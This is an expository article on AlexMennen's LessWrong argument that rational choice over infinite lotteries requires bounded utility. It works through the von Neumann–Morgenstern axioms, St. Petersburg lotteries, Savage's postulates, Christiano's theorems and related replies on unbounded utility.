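# AlexMennen's argument that rational choice over infinite lotteries requires bounded utility

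## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open about infinite lotteries

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent who follows it gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the products to get the option's expected utility. The agent then picks the option with the highest expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a rule of this kind in 1738. The theory's best-known foundation is a theorem from the 1940s, in which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if following the rule.

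The theory puts almost no constraints on the utilities, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether they may grow without limit. A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two fixed real numbers, and unbounded otherwise. Someone who values each additional life saved equally, no matter how many have already been saved, has an unbounded utility function.

*VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* (AlexMennen, 2013), a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, argues for two claims. The first is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem applies only to lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. The second is that an agent who also maximizes expected utility over lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes must have a bounded utility function. The second claim depends on a premise that the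 theorem does not supply, because the theorem covers only the finite case.

### The theorem and the lotteries it covers

In this literature, a lottery is any probability distribution over outcomes. A day at the beach with a 30 percent chance of rain is a lottery that gives a sunny beach with probability 0.7 and a wet beach with probability 0.3. A day at the museum, if nothing can spoil it, is also a lottery, with probability 1 on a single outcome. Lotteries can be combined into a new lottery, called a mixture. If a coin toss decides between the beach and the museum, the mixture gives a sunny beach with probability 0.35, a wet beach with probability 0.15 and the museum with probability 0.5. A lottery is finite if only finitely many outcomes have positive probability, and infinite otherwise.

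The four VNM axioms are conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N. A day-tripper who ranks sunny beach above museum and museum above wet beach must rank sunny beach above wet beach.
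- *Continuity*, or the Archimedean axiom: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, some mixture of A and C is worse than B and some other mixture is better. A bad enough forecast sends the day-tripper to the museum, and a good enough forecast, short of certainty, sends the same person to the beach. The axiom rules out people who dread a wet beach so much that no chance of one, however slight, is tolerable to them.
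- *Independence*: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a mixture of L and N to a mixture of M and N in the same proportions, whatever N is, so long as L and M have some weight. Suppose the car may fail to start, which would mean a day at home under either plan. That possibility gives the day-tripper no reason to switch plans.

An agent's preferences between finite lotteries satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u that assigns each outcome a real number, such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M if and only if L's expected utility is at least M's. If L gives outcomes x₁, …, xₘ the probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₘu(xₘ). The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (Hosoya, 2023) states the theorem in this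 form for finite lotteries, which mathematicians call simple probability measures.

The way utilities are assigned explains the restriction. The wet beach gets utility 0 and the sunny beach gets utility 1. At some probability of sun, say 0.6, the day-tripper is indifferent between the beach and the museum, so the museum gets utility 0.6. By independence, the day-tripper can replace "museum" with the equivalent beach gamble in any lottery over the three outcomes without making the lottery better or worse. Only two outcomes then remain, so the day-tripper ranks lotteries by their probability of sun, which equals their expected utility. A lottery over a hundred outcomes takes up to ninety-eight such swaps. With infinitely many outcomes, no finite number of swaps reduces the lottery to two. Any finite run of swaps leaves the agent indifferent, but none of the four axioms allows the inference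 that the whole infinite run does.

This does not mean that an agent who obeys the axioms has no opinion about infinite lotteries. AlexMennen points out that the theorem has a second formulation, closer to the original, which drops outcomes and applies the axioms to a set of lotteries directly. The set may include infinite ones. The theorem then gives every lottery L in the set a real number U(L), and these numbers respect mixtures:

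U(pL + (1 − p)M) = pU(L) + (1 − p)U(M).

An infinite lottery has a utility, but the axioms leave open how that utility relates to the utilities of its outcomes. AlexMennen calls it a "myth" that the relation must be the familiar one, U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … .

If the relation does hold for an agent, that agent satisfies what AlexMennen calls the extended von Neumann–Morgenstern hypothesis, which says that a rational agent maximizes expected utility over infinite lotteries as well as finite ones. AlexMennen offers this as a hypothesis about rationality and does not claim to prove it. The evidence for it is that the agent already maximizes expected utility over every finite lottery, which the post calls "very suggestive".

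LessWrong users often appeal to the VNM theorem when they say that a rational agent has a utility function, and they have argued in several threads over whether the theorem covers infinitely many outcomes. They have also argued over whether bounded utility is an ad hoc fix for certain paradoxes or a consequence of the axioms. Another user, Benja, had already explored agents that lack the continuity axiom, but AlexMennen mostly keeps all four axioms and asks how far they apply to infinite lotteries.

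### An agent that obeys the axioms and does not maximize expected utility

To show that the myth is false, AlexMennen constructs a counterexample. It needs infinitely many outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, …, because the theorem already covers every lottery when there are finitely many. We can write a lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. Getting x₁ for certain is (1, 0, 0, …), getting x₂ for certain is (0, 1, 0, …), and an even chance of the two is (½, ½, 0, …). These lists are vectors, so we can add them entry by entry and multiply them by numbers. A mixture of two lotteries is a weighted sum of their lists.

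A basis of a vector space is a set of vectors from which every vector in the space arises in exactly one way as a weighted sum of finitely many members. Because of the word "finitely", the sure outcomes are not a basis for a space that contains infinite lotteries. Finite sums of them only ever produce lists with finitely many non-zero entries. Consider the lottery

L* = (½, ¼, ⅛, …),

in which xₙ has probability 1/2ⁿ. A fair coin produces it: toss until heads comes up, and deliver xₙ if that happens on toss n. No finite sum of sure outcomes equals L*, so L* can join the sure outcomes as a further, independent member of a basis. The axiom of choice, the principle that one can select a member from each of any collection of non-empty sets even without a rule for selecting, guarantees that some basis of the whole space contains all of these vectors and whatever others it needs.

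A linear function on the space can take any values on a basis, and those values determine it everywhere. So let U be 0 on every sure outcome, 1 on L*, and 0 on the remaining basis vectors, though any values would work for those. The agent prefers one lottery to another when the first has higher U.

All four axioms hold. Completeness holds because U assigns every lottery a real number, and any two real numbers can be compared. Transitivity holds because "at least as large as" is transitive for real numbers. For continuity, suppose U(A) < U(B) < U(C). The mixture pA + (1 − p)C has the value pU(A) + (1 − p)U(C), which falls continuously from U(C) to U(A) as p goes from 0 to 1, so it is above U(B) for p near 0 and below it for p near 1. For independence, suppose A and B are each mixed with the same lottery N, with weight p on A or B and 1 − p on N. The values of the two mixtures differ by p(U(A)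 − U(B)), which has the same sign as U(A) − U(B) whenever p is positive.

Yet the agent does not maximize expected utility. Every outcome has utility 0, so the expected utility of L* is ½·0 + ¼·0 + ⅛·0 + … = 0, the same as for any sure outcome. But the agent values L* at 1, so it strictly prefers L* to every outcome that L* could deliver.

The agent values its position more after each tail, even though it considers all the prizes equally good. After one tail, x₁ is no longer possible and the agent faces a new lottery T₁ = (0, ½, ¼, …). Since L* is an even mixture of x₁ and T₁, the mixture rule gives 1 = ½·0 + ½U(T₁), so T₁ has the value 2. After two tails the value is 4, and after k tails it is 2ᵏ. The agent's utilities for lotteries therefore have no upper limit, although its utilities for outcomes are all 0. It differs from an expected utility maximizer because each axiom concerns mixtures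 of two lotteries at a time and so constrains only finite sums, not because its utilities for outcomes are unbounded.

A commenter on the post made the same point using three vector spaces built from the set of outcomes. The smallest contains the weighted sums of finitely many outcomes. The next also contains infinite sums, if the absolute values of their weights have a finite total. The largest contains every infinite sum. All lotteries are in the middle space, because their weights add up to 1, but only the finite ones are in the smallest. The commenter read the VNM theorem as being about linear functionals on the smallest space, which are functions from vectors to numbers that preserve finite weighted sums. On that space, a functional's values on the outcomes determine all its other values. On the two larger spaces they do not, because linearity alone does not guarantee that infinite sums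 are preserved. Guaranteeing this on the middle space requires also assuming continuity, which makes utility bounded, for reasons that come from the St. Petersburg paradox. AlexMennen replied that this was a better explanation than the post's own.

The continuity in that last step is much stronger than the VNM axiom of the same name. The axiom concerns mixtures of two fixed lotteries as the proportions shift, while the commenter's condition applies to any sequence of vectors that approaches a limit. L* shows the difference. Cutting its list off after the first N entries removes a total weight of only 1/2ᴺ, so the shortened lists approach L* as N grows. But U assigns 0 to every shortened list and 1 to L*.

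### Whether the agent needs the axiom of choice

AlexMennen's construction relies on the axiom of choice for its basis, and he asks whether anyone can build such an agent without it. A commenter guessed that the existence of these agents is independent of ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory without the axiom of choice) but requires less than the full axiom.

Part of the agent can be built without the axiom of choice. Suppose the agent ranks only those lotteries in which, from some point on, the probability of xₙ equals c/2ⁿ for a fixed number c, and ranks them by c. For L* itself c is 1, for T₁ it is 2, and for every finite lottery it is 0. Any mixture of two of these lotteries is another of the same kind, its c is the corresponding mixture of theirs, and all four axioms hold. This is AlexMennen's agent on a smaller domain, with an explicit rule. The rule assigns no c to other infinite lotteries,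 such as one in which the probability of xₙ is proportional to 1/n², but completeness over all lotteries requires the agent to rank those too. The basis extends the ranking to them.

ZF is not enough for that larger task. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory, a mathematical universe that satisfies ZF and a weaker form of choice called dependent choice, in which every set of real numbers has the Baire property. This means that each set differs from an open set only by a set that is negligible in a precise topological sense. Full choice rules this out. Karagila, in *The Axiom of Choice and Self-Duality of Vector Spaces*, derives from this property that every linear functional on a Banach space is continuous. A Banach space is a vector space with a notion of size in which any sequence of vectors that get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit inside the space. According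 to *Large cardinals and continuity of coordinate functionals of filter bases* (2020), Garnir and Wright had separately reached results of this type, Garnir from the measurability of all sets of reals and Wright from the Baire property.

A skeptic might hesitate over Solovay's construction because it assumes that an inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite number, exists. *On geometrical characterizations of ℝ-linear mappings* (2020) notes that Saharon Shelah removed this assumption for the Baire property. If ZF is consistent, then so is ZF with dependent choice and the statement that every set of reals has the Baire property.

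The commenter's middle space is a Banach space, if the size of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and Karagila notes that it remains one without full choice. In a universe like Solovay's, this has a striking effect on the VNM axioms:

1. Let an agent rank all lotteries over x₁, x₂, …, finite and infinite, in obedience to the four axioms. The second formulation of the theorem, whose proof needs no choice, supplies a function U on lotteries that respects mixtures.
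2. Extend U to the whole middle space. A vector with no negative entries is a lottery multiplied by a number; for example, (2, 1, 0, …) is 3 times the lottery (⅔, ⅓, 0, …), so it gets 3 times that lottery's value. A vector with entries of both signs is one such vector minus another, and it gets the difference of their values. Because U respects mixtures, the result is a linear functional. Call it F.
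3. F is continuous, since in this universe all linear functionals on a Banach space are. So there is a positive number δ such that F lies between −1 and 1 on every vector of size δ or less.
4. Each sure outcome xₙ has size 1, so δ times xₙ has size δ. Its value under F is δu(xₙ), which must lie between −1 and 1. Hence u(xₙ) lies between −1/δ and 1/δ, for every n.

Utility is bounded, and the only premises about the agent were the four axioms applied to all countable lotteries. (If there are uncountably many outcomes with unbounded utilities, dependent choice is enough to pick out a sequence of outcomes with unbounded utilities, and the argument applies to that sequence.) Expected utility also follows. When a lottery L is cut off after N entries, the shortened lists approach the full one as N grows. By continuity, their values, which are the partial sums p₁u(x₁) + … + p_N u(x_N), approach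 U(L). AlexMennen's myth is therefore a theorem in Solovay's universe, where an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes must give L* the value 0 as well.

The answer to the post's question is therefore no. ZF does not prove that such an agent exists over all countable lotteries, even with dependent choice added, so the first half of the commenter's guess was right. The second half was also right, because the middle space has no more members than there are real numbers. A well-ordering of the reals is therefore enough to build the basis, and that assumption is much weaker than the full axiom of choice.

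This does not prove bounded utility from the axioms. The textbook *Functional Analysis* (2021) makes the corresponding point about unbounded operators, which is that nobody can give a constructive example of one on a Banach space because it is consistent with ZF that there are none. Solovay's model establishes only consistency with ZF, and ordinary mathematics includes the axiom of choice. With that axiom, AlexMennen's method produces agents with unbounded utility as readily as the agent above. If we keep the same basis but give xₙ the utility 2ⁿ instead of 0, and give L* any real number, such as 7, the resulting preferences cover every countable lottery and satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence by the same checks as before. Nobody will ever write down such an agent's preferences in full, and that may be a reason to think the agent irrational, but it relies on a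 standard of rationality beyond the four axioms.

The argument also requires the Banach space to be complete. An agent who ranks only finite lotteries can have the utilities u(xₙ) = 2ⁿ and maximize expected utility in any universe of set theory, including Solovay's, because the space of finite lotteries, the smallest of the three, lacks the limits that the argument needs. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms that admit some infinite lotteries and still permit unbounded utility, provided that every lottery in the agent's domain has a finite expected utility.

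So an argument for bounded utility has to specify which lotteries the agent must rank and add something to the VNM axioms. The addition could be a stronger form of continuity. Hosoya proves that utility is bounded if preferences between finite lotteries satisfy independence and are preserved in the limit (under the weak* topology). Hosoya considers this a drawback of the condition, because it excludes the square root and the logarithm, which economists routinely use for the utility of money. AlexMennen instead adds the extended VNM hypothesis, and with it the requirement that every infinite lottery have an expected utility for the agent to maximize.

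## A St. Petersburg lottery paid in utility

The original St. Petersburg game pays money. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. The expected payment is ½·2 + ¼·4 + ⅛·8 + …, which is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much for a ticket. Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money grows only like its logarithm, which makes the ticket's expected utility finite. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that if utility has no upper limit, larger prizes make the expected utility infinite again. The prizes only have to grow fast enough for their utilities to double with each additional toss.

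AlexMennen's proof uses a St. Petersburg lottery paid in utility. Suppose utility has no upper limit. Then for every positive integer n there is an outcome xₙ with u(xₙ) ≥ 2ⁿ. Let L* give xₙ the probability 1/2ⁿ. Each term of its expected utility is at least (1/2ⁿ)·2ⁿ = 1, so the first N terms add up to at least N, and L* has no finite expected utility. If utility has no lower limit, outcomes worth −2ⁿ or less give a sum that decreases without limit. But for an agent who satisfies the extended VNM hypothesis, every infinite lottery has a finite expected utility, so the agent's utility function must be bounded. Conversely, if utility is bounded, the sum converges for every lottery.

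This refutes unbounded utility only if we grant the extended VNM hypothesis. The previous section described an agent with u(xₙ) = 2ⁿ that values L* at 7 and obeys all four axioms. Someone defending this agent can reply that the divergent sum is the wrong way to value L*. Answering that reply requires a premise about preferences that people can judge without already accepting expected utility for infinite lotteries.

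### Outcome dominance

Suppose the coin has landed tails eight times. The agent now holds T₈, a ticket that pays x₉ with probability ½, x₁₀ with probability ¼, and so on. Before the first toss, each of the eight prizes now out of reach contributed 1 to the value of L*, and T₈ had weight 1/2⁸. So 7 = 8 + U(T₈)/2⁸, which gives

U(T₈) = 2⁸(7 − 8) = −256.

The smallest prize in T₈ is worth 512, yet this agent would give up the ticket for a sure outcome worth 0. The same problem arises if L* is worth any other number v, because after N tails the ticket is worth 2ᴺ(v − N), which is negative once N exceeds v.

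The agent violates outcome dominance, the principle that a lottery whose every outcome is at least as good as x is itself at least as good as x, and likewise for "at most as good". If we add this principle to the four axioms over all countable lotteries, both bounded utility and the expected utility rule follow:

1. Pick any outcome z and set u(z) = 0. Call a lottery good if all its outcomes are at least as good as z. By outcome dominance, every good lottery has a value of at least 0.
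2. Suppose the values of good lotteries had no upper limit. Then there would be good lotteries A₁, A₂, … with U(Aₖ) ≥ 2ᵏ. Their mixture M = ½A₁ + ¼A₂ + ⅛A₃ + … is also good. For any K, M consists of the first K of these lotteries and a good remainder, so the mixture rule gives U(M) ≥ K. No real number is at least K for every K. The values of good lotteries, and so the utilities of outcomes better than z, therefore stay below some number B.
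3. The mirror image of this argument puts a lower limit on the utilities of outcomes worse than z. Utility is bounded.
4. Cut a good lottery L off after N outcomes, and let q be the probability of the rest. By the mixture rule, U(L) differs from p₁u(x₁) + … + p_N u(x_N) by at most qB. Since q shrinks to 0 as N grows, U(L) equals the whole sum. The mirror argument covers lotteries whose outcomes are all worse than z, and every other lottery is a mixture of the two kinds.

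Leonard Savage used a stronger form of outcome dominance in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Savage's agent ranks acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to every state of the world. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), the first six of Savage's postulates suffice for a utility function on acts with finitely many consequences. The seventh, P7, covers acts with infinitely many. It says that if act f is at least as good as every possible consequence of act g, then f is at least as good as g, and if every possible consequence of g is at least as good as f, then g is at least as good as f. Outcome dominance is the special case in which f has the same consequence in every state. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) states the resulting theorem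 that an agent satisfies all seven postulates exactly when it maximizes the expectation of a bounded utility function.

Savage had not foreseen that his axioms imply bounded utility. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) recounts that Fishburn and Savage discovered this later, and that Savage added a footnote about it to the 1972 edition. AlexMennen's conclusion was therefore decades old in Savage's setting. Fishburn's version of the theorem needs slightly less than P7, because its condition applies only when f is strictly better than every consequence of g.

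Outcome dominance is hard to give up because it does not depend on how anyone weighs small chances of large prizes. Rejecting it means accepting that a lottery can be worse than every outcome it could produce, or better than every one.

### Preferences preserved in the limit

The second premise is closure in the strong topology. This means that if lotteries A₁, A₂, … are each at least as good as B and converge in total variation to A, then A is at least as good as B. Convergence in total variation means that the largest difference between the probabilities that Aₙ and A assign to any set of outcomes shrinks to 0 as n grows.

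Let Aₙ give a prize worth n with probability 1/n and an outcome worth 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 1 for every n, so each Aₙ is as good as a sure outcome worth 1. But as n grows, the chance of a prize approaches 0, so the lotteries converge to a sure outcome worth 0. By closure, that outcome would have to be at least as good as a sure outcome worth 1. Bounded utility prevents this because the prizes can't grow without limit, so the expected utility of Aₙ falls to 0 along with the probability of winning.

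Every lottery in this argument is finite, so an agent with unbounded utility violates closure even if it never considers an infinite lottery. If the agent ranks infinite lotteries, closure requires it to rank them by expected utility too, because the value of a shortened lottery must approach the value of the full lottery. Closure is a weaker premise than the one in Hosoya's theorem, because fewer sequences converge in total variation than in the weak* topology.

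Even so, closure is less persuasive than outcome dominance. Someone who values every additional life equally thinks that a one-in-n chance of saving n lives is as good as saving one for certain, however large n is. To that person, closure just denies their view. It may still be a reasonable condition, but it gives a believer in unbounded utility little reason to change their mind.

### Infinite values

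Letting the agent value L* at infinity, a natural reply, breaks the continuity axiom. Suppose x₁ is worth 2 and x₂ is worth 4. Since x₁ is worse than x₂ and x₂ is worse than L*, continuity requires some mixture of x₁ and L* to be worse than x₂. But any mixture with a positive chance of L*, even one in a trillion, has infinite value, so none is worse than x₂.

Independence also fails if ∞ is the only infinite value. A 50% chance of L* and a 50% chance of x₁ would be worth ∞, the same as L* for certain, but independence requires the mixture to be worse. The hyperreal numbers avoid this because they include many infinite numbers of different sizes. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives the St. Petersburg gamble the value log₂ ω, where ω is a particular infinite number, and a chance p of the gamble is then worth p times as much. Continuity still fails, for the same reason as before.

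In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) object to every value of this kind. A shortened ticket that pays nothing after n tosses is worth n. The full ticket is better than every such shortened ticket, so it is better than any finite prize. Any outcome better than every finite prize is also better than the ticket, because the ticket always pays something finite. So every possible outcome is either worse or better than the ticket. If some outcome had the value log₂ ω, the hyperreal theory would rank it equal to the ticket, even though the ticket is certain to pay less.

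### Giving up continuity

The agent might drop the continuity axiom. Benja's *Math appendix for "Why you must maximize expected utility"* proves that much of the VNM theorem holds without it. Lottery A counts as much better than lottery B if every lottery close enough to A is better than every lottery close enough to B. If the agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, some utility function gives A the higher expected utility exactly when A is much better than B. For someone who would not accept any added risk of endless torture to save a finite number of lives, expected utility depends only on the probability of torture, and the lives saved break ties.

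Benja's proof assumes finitely many outcomes, so it does not cover the St. Petersburg lottery. AlexMennen found the approach compelling but doubted that it helped with that lottery. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) gives a more general theory that does not require preferences to be continuous, bounded or even transitive. It is harder to say whether unbounded preferences over infinite lotteries can obey the other principles that make expected utility attractive.

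In 2022 the computer scientist Paul Christiano proved several theorems on LessWrong that answer no. They do not assume a real-valued utility function, and the first does not even assume that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries. It derives a contradiction from three properties:

- *Antisymmetry*: A is never both better and worse than B.
- *Unbounded utilities*: there are outcomes y₀, y₁, y₂, … such that each yₖ, including y₀, is worse than an even chance of yₖ₊₁ and y₀. Relative to y₀, each of y₁, y₂, … is more than twice as good as the one before.
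- *Dominance*: if each Aᵢ is worse than the corresponding Bᵢ, then a mixture of the Aᵢ is worse than the mixture of the Bᵢ with the same probabilities.

For the proof, let

Y = ½y₀ + ¼y₁ + ⅛y₂ + … .

By the second property, y₀ is worse than ½y₀ + ½y₁, y₁ is worse than ½y₀ + ½y₂, y₂ is worse than ½y₀ + ½y₃, and so on. By dominance, replacing each outcome in Y with the corresponding better lottery produces a lottery better than Y. But in this new lottery, y₀ has probability ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½, y₁ has ¼, y₂ has ⅛, and so on, the same probabilities as in Y. So Y is better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

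Another of Christiano's theorems concerns agents for whom outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Consider a lottery over outcomes worth 1, −2, 4, −8, … with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, …. The terms of its expected utility are ½, −½, ½, −½, …. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, each pair is a lottery worth 0, so the whole lottery should be worth 0. But if we set the first outcome aside and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, the lottery gives a ½ chance of an outcome worth 1 and otherwise a mixture of lotteries worth 0, so it should be better than 0. The main premise is only that an agent who is indifferent between x and each of several lotteries is also indifferent between x and any mixture of them. Many people who think that good lives add up without limit think the same of suffering, so this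 theorem applies to them.

Russell and Isaacs trace the conflict to a principle they call Countable Independence, which extends the independence axiom to infinite mixtures. It says that replacing each part of a mixture with something at least as good never makes the mixture worse, and makes it better if any part with positive probability improves. An agent violates this principle if it ranks a lottery above all of that lottery's prizes. L* is a mixture of its prizes, and a mixture of copies of L* with the same weights is also L*. If L* is better than each prize, replacing every prize with a copy of L* should therefore make L* better than itself. The agent that values L* at 7 satisfies continuity but also violates Countable Independence, because it ranks T₈ below all of T₈'s prizes.

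But Countable Independence does not require continuity. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She compares plans by their chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. For her, the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, yet she still satisfies Countable Independence. In a separate 2020 paper, Russell proved that all complete and transitive rankings that satisfy Countable Independence have a similar form. Each outcome gets a possibly infinite list of numbers between −1 and 1, and the agent compares the expected first entries, then the expected second entries if the first are equal, and so on. Without continuity, an agent can therefore have infinitely valuable goals, but it cannot have an endless series of goals each at least twice as good as the last.

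### Paying to swap any prize for a fresh ticket

The case for Countable Independence rests largely on what happens to people who violate it. Lin, another of Russell and Isaacs's characters, values every additional dollar equally and holds ticket A for the original St. Petersburg game. Someone is about to tell Lin what A has won and then offer to sell Lin ticket B, for a separate run of coin tosses, for $100.

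Suppose ticket A has won $16. Ticket B has not been drawn yet, so it is worth more to Lin than any finite sum, and Lin pays $100 to swap A for B. Lin would do the same after winning $1,048,576, or any other prize. Hearing the result therefore leads Lin to exchange A for B minus $100, which has the same chances as A but with every payoff $100 lower. If Lin foresees this, Lin will pay $50 to avoid hearing the result. But Lin could have listened, declined the swap and kept both the prize and the $50.

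Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that such a sequence of choices need not be irrational, since each choice is reasonable when the person makes it and nobody controls their future self. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defense would also excuse people who violate the ordinary, finite independence axiom, and similar stories about foreseeable losses are among the best arguments for that axiom. Anyone who relies on those arguments in the finite case has to explain why they don't also apply when a question has infinitely many possible answers. Limiting independence to lotteries that are no better than their best prize would be consistent, but Lin would still pay to avoid free information.

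Some intuitions also favor unbounded utility, and Russell and Isaacs admit that they do not know what to make of them. Vann McGee observed that someone with bounded utility must be willing to give up a thousand years of happiness, if those years are far enough in the future, for a Snickers bar today. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne described a Methuselah who would pay a dollar for any chance above zero of extra years of life, as long as there were enough of them. Methuselah's preferences seem coherent, but they generate a St. Petersburg lottery in years of life, and with it Lin's problem.

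### Whether the axioms are at fault

If unbounded utility is reasonable, then something is wrong with any set of axioms that excludes it. Wakker takes this view of Savage's system. Others had mainly blamed P7 and the continuity-like P6, but Wakker blames the requirement that the agent rank every possible act, including those with infinite or undefined expected utility. Wakker knows of no sensible complete ranking for such acts.

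That requirement causes another problem, even when utility is bounded. The probabilities in Savage's theorem are only finitely additive, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events need not add up to the probability that one of them occurs. So an agent can be certain that some positive whole number will come up, yet assign each number probability 0. If one act gives 1/n units of utility when n comes up, and another always gives 0, the first is better in every state. But the numbers up to N have a total probability of 0, and the first act gives less than 1/N if a larger number comes up, so its expected utility is less than 1/N for every N. Its expected utility is therefore 0, and the agent is indifferent between the two acts.

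*Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) derives failures of strict dominance from this kind of division into events of probability 0. Shuo Li, who worked on the proofs with Jingni Yang, reports that under the axiom of constructibility, an additional assumption about sets, every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms is indifferent between some act and another that strictly dominates it. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* uses this result against the claim that expected utility protects an agent from exploitation. P7 still holds, because it excludes only a strict preference for the worse act. AlexMennen's lotteries do not have this problem because their probabilities add up to 1 across the outcomes, so improving every prize always raises a bounded expected utility.

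Wakker allows unbounded utility by letting the agent rank a smaller set of lotteries, which must include all the finite ones, and by adding a condition called truncation-continuity. Truncating a lottery at a prize y means replacing every better prize with y. Truncation-continuity requires that if a lottery is better than some finite lottery F, then some truncation of it is also better than F, and a mirror condition applies to very bad outcomes. For example, a lottery that pays a prize worth n with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each positive integer n, has an expected utility of 2. An agent who valued it at 3 would prefer it to a sure prize worth 2.5, but every truncation is worth less than 2, so truncation-continuity rules this preference out.

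With this condition, Wakker proves expected utility theorems for both Savage's acts and von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. The theorems allow unbounded utility and cover familiar cases such as normal distributions, but they don't cover the St. Petersburg lottery, L*. Wakker requires every lottery in the set to be exactly as good as some finite lottery. L* truncated at a prize worth 2ᴺ has the value N + 1, and L* is at least as good as all its truncations, so it is better than every finite lottery.

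Wakker's theorems are compatible with AlexMennen's proof. The disagreement is over whether a rational agent must have a preference about L*. An agent that has to choose between L* and something else will end up with one of them even if it hasn't ranked them, so leaving L* unranked is safe only for an agent that never faces such a choice.

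## An agent whose beliefs rule the lottery out

An agent with unbounded utility might avoid the problem posed by the St. Petersburg lottery by never believing that it faces that lottery. In a LessWrong comment, AlexMennen calls this the standard response to the argument for bounded utility. According to this response, some agents' utility functions don't have to give L* a value, because no finite amount of evidence could convince those agents that L* is on offer.

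AlexMennen's example is an agent whose prior, meaning its probabilities before any evidence, makes xₙ less likely by a factor of 3 at each step. Let the prior P give xₙ the probability 2/3ⁿ, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and let u(xₙ) = 2ⁿ. The expected utility of P is

2·(2/3) + 2·(2/3)² + 2·(2/3)³ + … = 4.

Now the agent receives evidence to which it had given the probability q. The new probability of xₙ is the prior probability of xₙ and the evidence together, divided by q, so it is at most (2/3ⁿ)/q. No outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the new expected utility is at most 4/q, or 4 million if q is one in a million. To end up believing in L*, the agent would need 1/2ⁿ ≤ (2/3ⁿ)/q, and therefore q ≤ 2(2/3)ⁿ, for every n. The right-hand side shrinks to 0 as n grows, so no evidence with a positive probability can bring the agent to believe in L*.

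A lottery is reachable if evidence with positive prior probability could lead the agent to believe that it faces that lottery. For this agent, each reachable lottery has a number C such that no outcome is more than C times as likely under the lottery as under P.

Anyone can toss a coin, but L* is still unreachable for this agent because it must doubt that the larger prizes would be delivered. Suppose the agent gives a probability of one in a thousand to meeting a stranger who tosses a fair coin and promises xₙ if the first heads comes on toss n. It then meets such a stranger and trusts the coin. Its probability for x₃₀ can now be at most 2,000/3³⁰, while its probability that the first heads comes on toss 30 is 1/2³⁰. If that happens, the agent can give the stranger at most about a 1 percent chance of delivering the prize. For toss 40 the limit is about one in 5,500, and it keeps falling as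 the prizes grow, whatever the stranger's credentials.

### Ranking fewer lotteries

Commenters on Christiano's 2022 theorems defended a general version of this response. One argued that unbounded utility causes no trouble for an agent who considers extreme outcomes improbable enough to keep expected utility finite. Such an agent ranks a set of lotteries that is closed under finite mixtures and under learning from evidence, but not under countable mixtures.

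The reachable lotteries form a set of this kind. Each sure outcome xₙ is reachable, since evidence that establishes xₙ has prior probability 2/3ⁿ. Any finite mixture of sure outcomes is reachable too. But L*, the countable mixture ½x₁ + ¼x₂ + ⅛x₃ + …, is not reachable. The VNM axioms still make sense on this smaller set, but Christiano's proofs do not work there because they use countable mixtures outside it.

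Other commenters proposed that an agent's beliefs at any one time should give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes, perhaps because a finite brain can consider only finitely many. Christiano objected that one could start listing the ways the universe might be and never stop. Restricting each decision to finitely many outcomes doesn't obviously help. If a child may one day face any of infinitely many decisions, the parents' decision about how to raise the child has infinitely many possible outcomes. The proposal's main defender conceded that the beliefs of someone who keeps listing possibilities look like a sequence of longer and longer lists. With unbounded utility, the value of an option may never converge as the list grows.

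Christiano agreed that someone with unbounded utility could reasonably refuse to rank all lotteries, but doubted that this was an adequate defense of unbounded utility. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and then discovers that B can never happen. The discovery removes the practical problem, but it gives no reason to trust the intuitions that produced the cycle. Christiano applies the same reasoning to the intuition that one should accept a 1 percent risk to double the size of the world. In his view, if this intuition leads to contradictions about L*, they count against it even if nobody will ever face L*. He treats them as some evidence against the intuition rather than a refutation. That seems right, since intuitions about remote cases often fail without discrediting those about ordinary ones.

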